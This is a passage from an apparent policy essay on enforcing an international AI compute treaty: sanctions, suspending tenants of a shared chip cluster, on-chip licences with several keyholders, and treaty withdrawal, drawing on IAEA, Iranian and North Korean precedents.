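An AI treaty could weaken an excuse like Iran's by forbidding its members to attack any cluster on the treaty's register. India and Pakistan signed a similar agreement about their nuclear installations in 1988, and they still exchange lists of them every January. The promise would not bind states outside the treaty, and members might break it in a war.

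### Pressure on a state or a company

The IAEA's Board can report a state for non-compliance. If the state doesn't correct it within a reasonable time, Article XII of the agency's statute also lets the Board cut off aid from the agency or its members and call for the return of materials and equipment they have supplied. The agency can also suspend the state's rights as a member. These powers matter most when a country depends on supplies provided through the agency, and neither North Korea nor Iran depended on them much.

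Many states hosting a pooled cluster would be more dependent on foreign suppliers, because they cannot make advanced chips. But a treaty body could use this dependence only if the suppliers, or the governments that license their exports, agreed to act for it. The table compares the main forms of pressure on the cluster in H.

| Pressure | Time before it hurts | Who controls it | Who else it hurts |
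|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending one tenant | Minutes | The operator, under H's law | The tenant's customers |
| Letting chip licences expire | Days | Whoever holds the keys | Everyone using the same chips |
| Fining the operator | Months | H's regulator and courts | All the owners |
| Taking away membership rights | Months or years | The treaty's members | Almost nobody |
| Cutting off new chips, parts and support | Months or years | Suppliers and their governments | The other tenants |
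| Trade and financial sanctions | Months or years | The Security Council or large economies | Ordinary people and trading partners |

If X refuses, the obvious first step is to suspend it. The operator would block X's account but keep its files, since deleting them would destroy the evidence. At $2 per chip-hour, 90,000 idle chips would cost about $4.3 million a day, and most of the loss would fall on X if its contract made it keep paying. But if Y wanted those chips, it would have a reason to accuse X, so the founding agreement should bar the other partners from using a suspended tenant's capacity until the case is over. Suspension does little if X has already finished its model and moved it elsewhere.

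None of this works if H refuses, because the operator answers to H. A fine on the operator has the same weakness, and it can also punish the wrong party. If A, B and H own the operator equally, a €15 million fine for hiding X's records costs each of them €5 million, including the two that wanted to disclose. Fining X directly would be fairer. Putting the operator under an outside administrator, as Euratom can, would also need H's cooperation.

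A government that loses its membership rights in a treaty body loses mainly prestige and influence. In April 2021, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention took away Syria's vote and its right to hold office in the OPCW, a year after investigators had blamed Syria's air force for sarin and chlorine attacks. The Assad government showed no sign of becoming more open. The penalty might matter more under an AI treaty if it also took away a member's vote on who may buy chips, or the export certificate that Trager and colleagues propose.

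Withdrawing hardware is slow. H would be unlikely to return 12,500 servers on request, and cutting off spare parts takes effect gradually. If 5% of the chips failed each year and H could not replace them, it would still have 86% of them after three years. But the chips would be old by then, and a ban on new ones might worry H more.

Sanctions can do far more damage, but they depend on politics outside the treaty. After the IAEA reported Iran to the UN Security Council in February 2006, the Council took more than ten months to impose its first sanctions. The 2015 nuclear deal suspended them and included a clause for restoring them. If a party to the deal complained of serious non-performance, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Iran's supporters on the Council could not use their own vetoes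 to stop the sanctions from returning. Britain, France and Germany used the clause in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month, although Russia and China do not accept that they are valid.

Iran still keeps inspectors out of the bombed sites. Sanctions probably helped persuade it to negotiate before 2015, but at that time it was also offered relief in return for access. By late 2025 it had been bombed as well as sanctioned, and it had less reason to expect relief. An AI treaty could copy the default rule, but it should also state in advance which disclosure would end the penalties.

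B could also put some pressure on H. International law allows an injured state to suspend some of its duties towards the state that wronged it, if the response is proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. For example, B could withhold its share of the running costs until H released the log, though that might also stop Y's jobs. The law is less settled on whether a state that was not directly injured, such as C, may do the same.

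### Chip licences with several keyholders

In principle, the partners could stop a cluster without H's help if its chips needed regular permission to work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a design by the researcher James Petrie in which thousands of security blocks inside a chip each check a licence. Ten thousand blocks of up to 40,000 transistors each would use at most 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors.

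With several keyholders, a renewal might go like this:

1. The chip starts with an allowance of work and counts it down.
2. Before the allowance runs out, the chip produces a random number, which goes to the keyholders with its serial number.
3. Each keyholder that agrees to a renewal signs a message containing both numbers and a new allowance.
4. The chip checks the signatures against public keys that the manufacturer built into it permanently. Because the random number is new each time, nobody can reuse an old licence.
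5. If too few signatures are valid, the chip stops when its allowance is gone.

The five keyholders could be A, B, H, the body and a state, N, that owns no part of the cluster. If renewal takes three of the five signatures, H cannot keep the chips running alone, and A cannot switch them off alone. But A, B and H could together renew the licences forever, even if all three were hiding the same run. Requiring four signatures would let the body and N stop the chips together.

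Requiring more keyholders to sign makes accidents and obstruction more likely. The last column below is based on each keyholder having an independent 10% chance of failing to sign in a given month.

| Signatures needed | How many must refuse to stop the chips | Chance of an unintended stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 0.001% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 41% |

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) mentions proposals for the last kind of arrangement, in which any signatory could halt AI development by withholding its key. That would be a strong deterrent but would also give every signatory a veto over everyone's computing. Real keyholders would not act independently. If A, B and N were military allies, for example, a rule of three would in practice give their alliance control of the cluster.

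An allowance of a week's work for the whole cluster is about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Keyholders could issue smaller allowances, but then a short network failure might shut down a hospital's model. They could reduce that risk by stopping only X's chips, if the operator kept X on a fixed set of racks. Otherwise the scheduler could move X's jobs to chips with valid licences.

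A group of keyholders might also abuse the power, for instance by threatening a shutdown to win a trade dispute. The treaty could require the reviewer to publish a finding before anyone withheld a signature, but the chips could not check whether the finding was honest. A's ministry would be especially reluctant to let foreigners switch off its computers during a war. If enough keyholders lost their keys, a cluster worth several billion dollars would stop working for good, because nobody could change the public keys inside the chips.

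Treaty designers like the idea, but engineering has not caught up with it. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements. Four include kill switches and three include offline licensing, with one including both. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a finding that no working prototypes of these on-chip mechanisms exist, and an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them. Widespread use would take another four years. If work had begun when the paper appeared in April 2026, offline licensing would become common some time between late 2031 and 2034.

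Until then, the last resort is to cut the power. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that gathering chips into known buildings lets an operator do this for all of them from one point. In H, though, someone still has to compel the operator to act.

### Leaving the treaty

A government that expects to lose a dispute can also leave the treaty. The NPT allows this on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have put the state's supreme interests at risk. A senior Iranian lawmaker said in TASS's *Iran's Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal* that a withdrawal bill is ready and that parliament can pass it quickly once the leadership decides. The foreign ministry's spokesman said no decision to withdraw had been made, according to Vestnik Kavkaza. If Iran did leave, its inspection agreement would also end.

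Finke suggests requiring four months' notice to withdraw from an agreement limiting AI. In his scenario, a state outside the agreement has obtained enough chips to catch up and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months, so signatories would still have time to leave and stay ahead. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a study he cites. In 120 days the cluster in H could do about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, four times X's run, so monitoring would have to continue until the last day of the notice period.

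The notice period can also give the body time to save evidence. When H gave notice, the operator would have to stop deleting records and send a full copy of the job log abroad. Inspectors could count the chips and photograph the cabling in the first two weeks. A 1% sample of a year's stored traffic, about 13 petabytes, would take 12 days to send over a line carrying 100 gigabits per second:

13 × 10¹⁵ × 8 ÷ 10¹¹ ≈ 1.04 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 12 days

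The treaty should allow any open inquiry to continue after H leaves. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties supports this, because leaving a treaty does not cancel a state's responsibility for earlier breaches. Chip suppliers could also write into their sales contracts a right to take the chips back. In 2009, the Security Council encouraged nuclear exporters to reserve a similar right for cases where buyers left or broke their inspection agreements.

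North Korea later exploited a gap in the notice rule. In January 2003 it announced that it would be out of the NPT the next day, because it had suspended its 1993 notice with only one day left to run. Finke notes that the UN does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, but North Korea had already expelled the inspectors. An AI treaty should require a state that suspends its withdrawal notice to serve the full notice period again if it later decides to leave.

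A longer notice period would not have helped much in 1993. The inspection agreement stayed in force throughout the three months, and North Korea still kept inspectors away from the two sites. If H behaved the same way, the body would have only the hashes, log copies and key shares that had left the country before the notice arrived.
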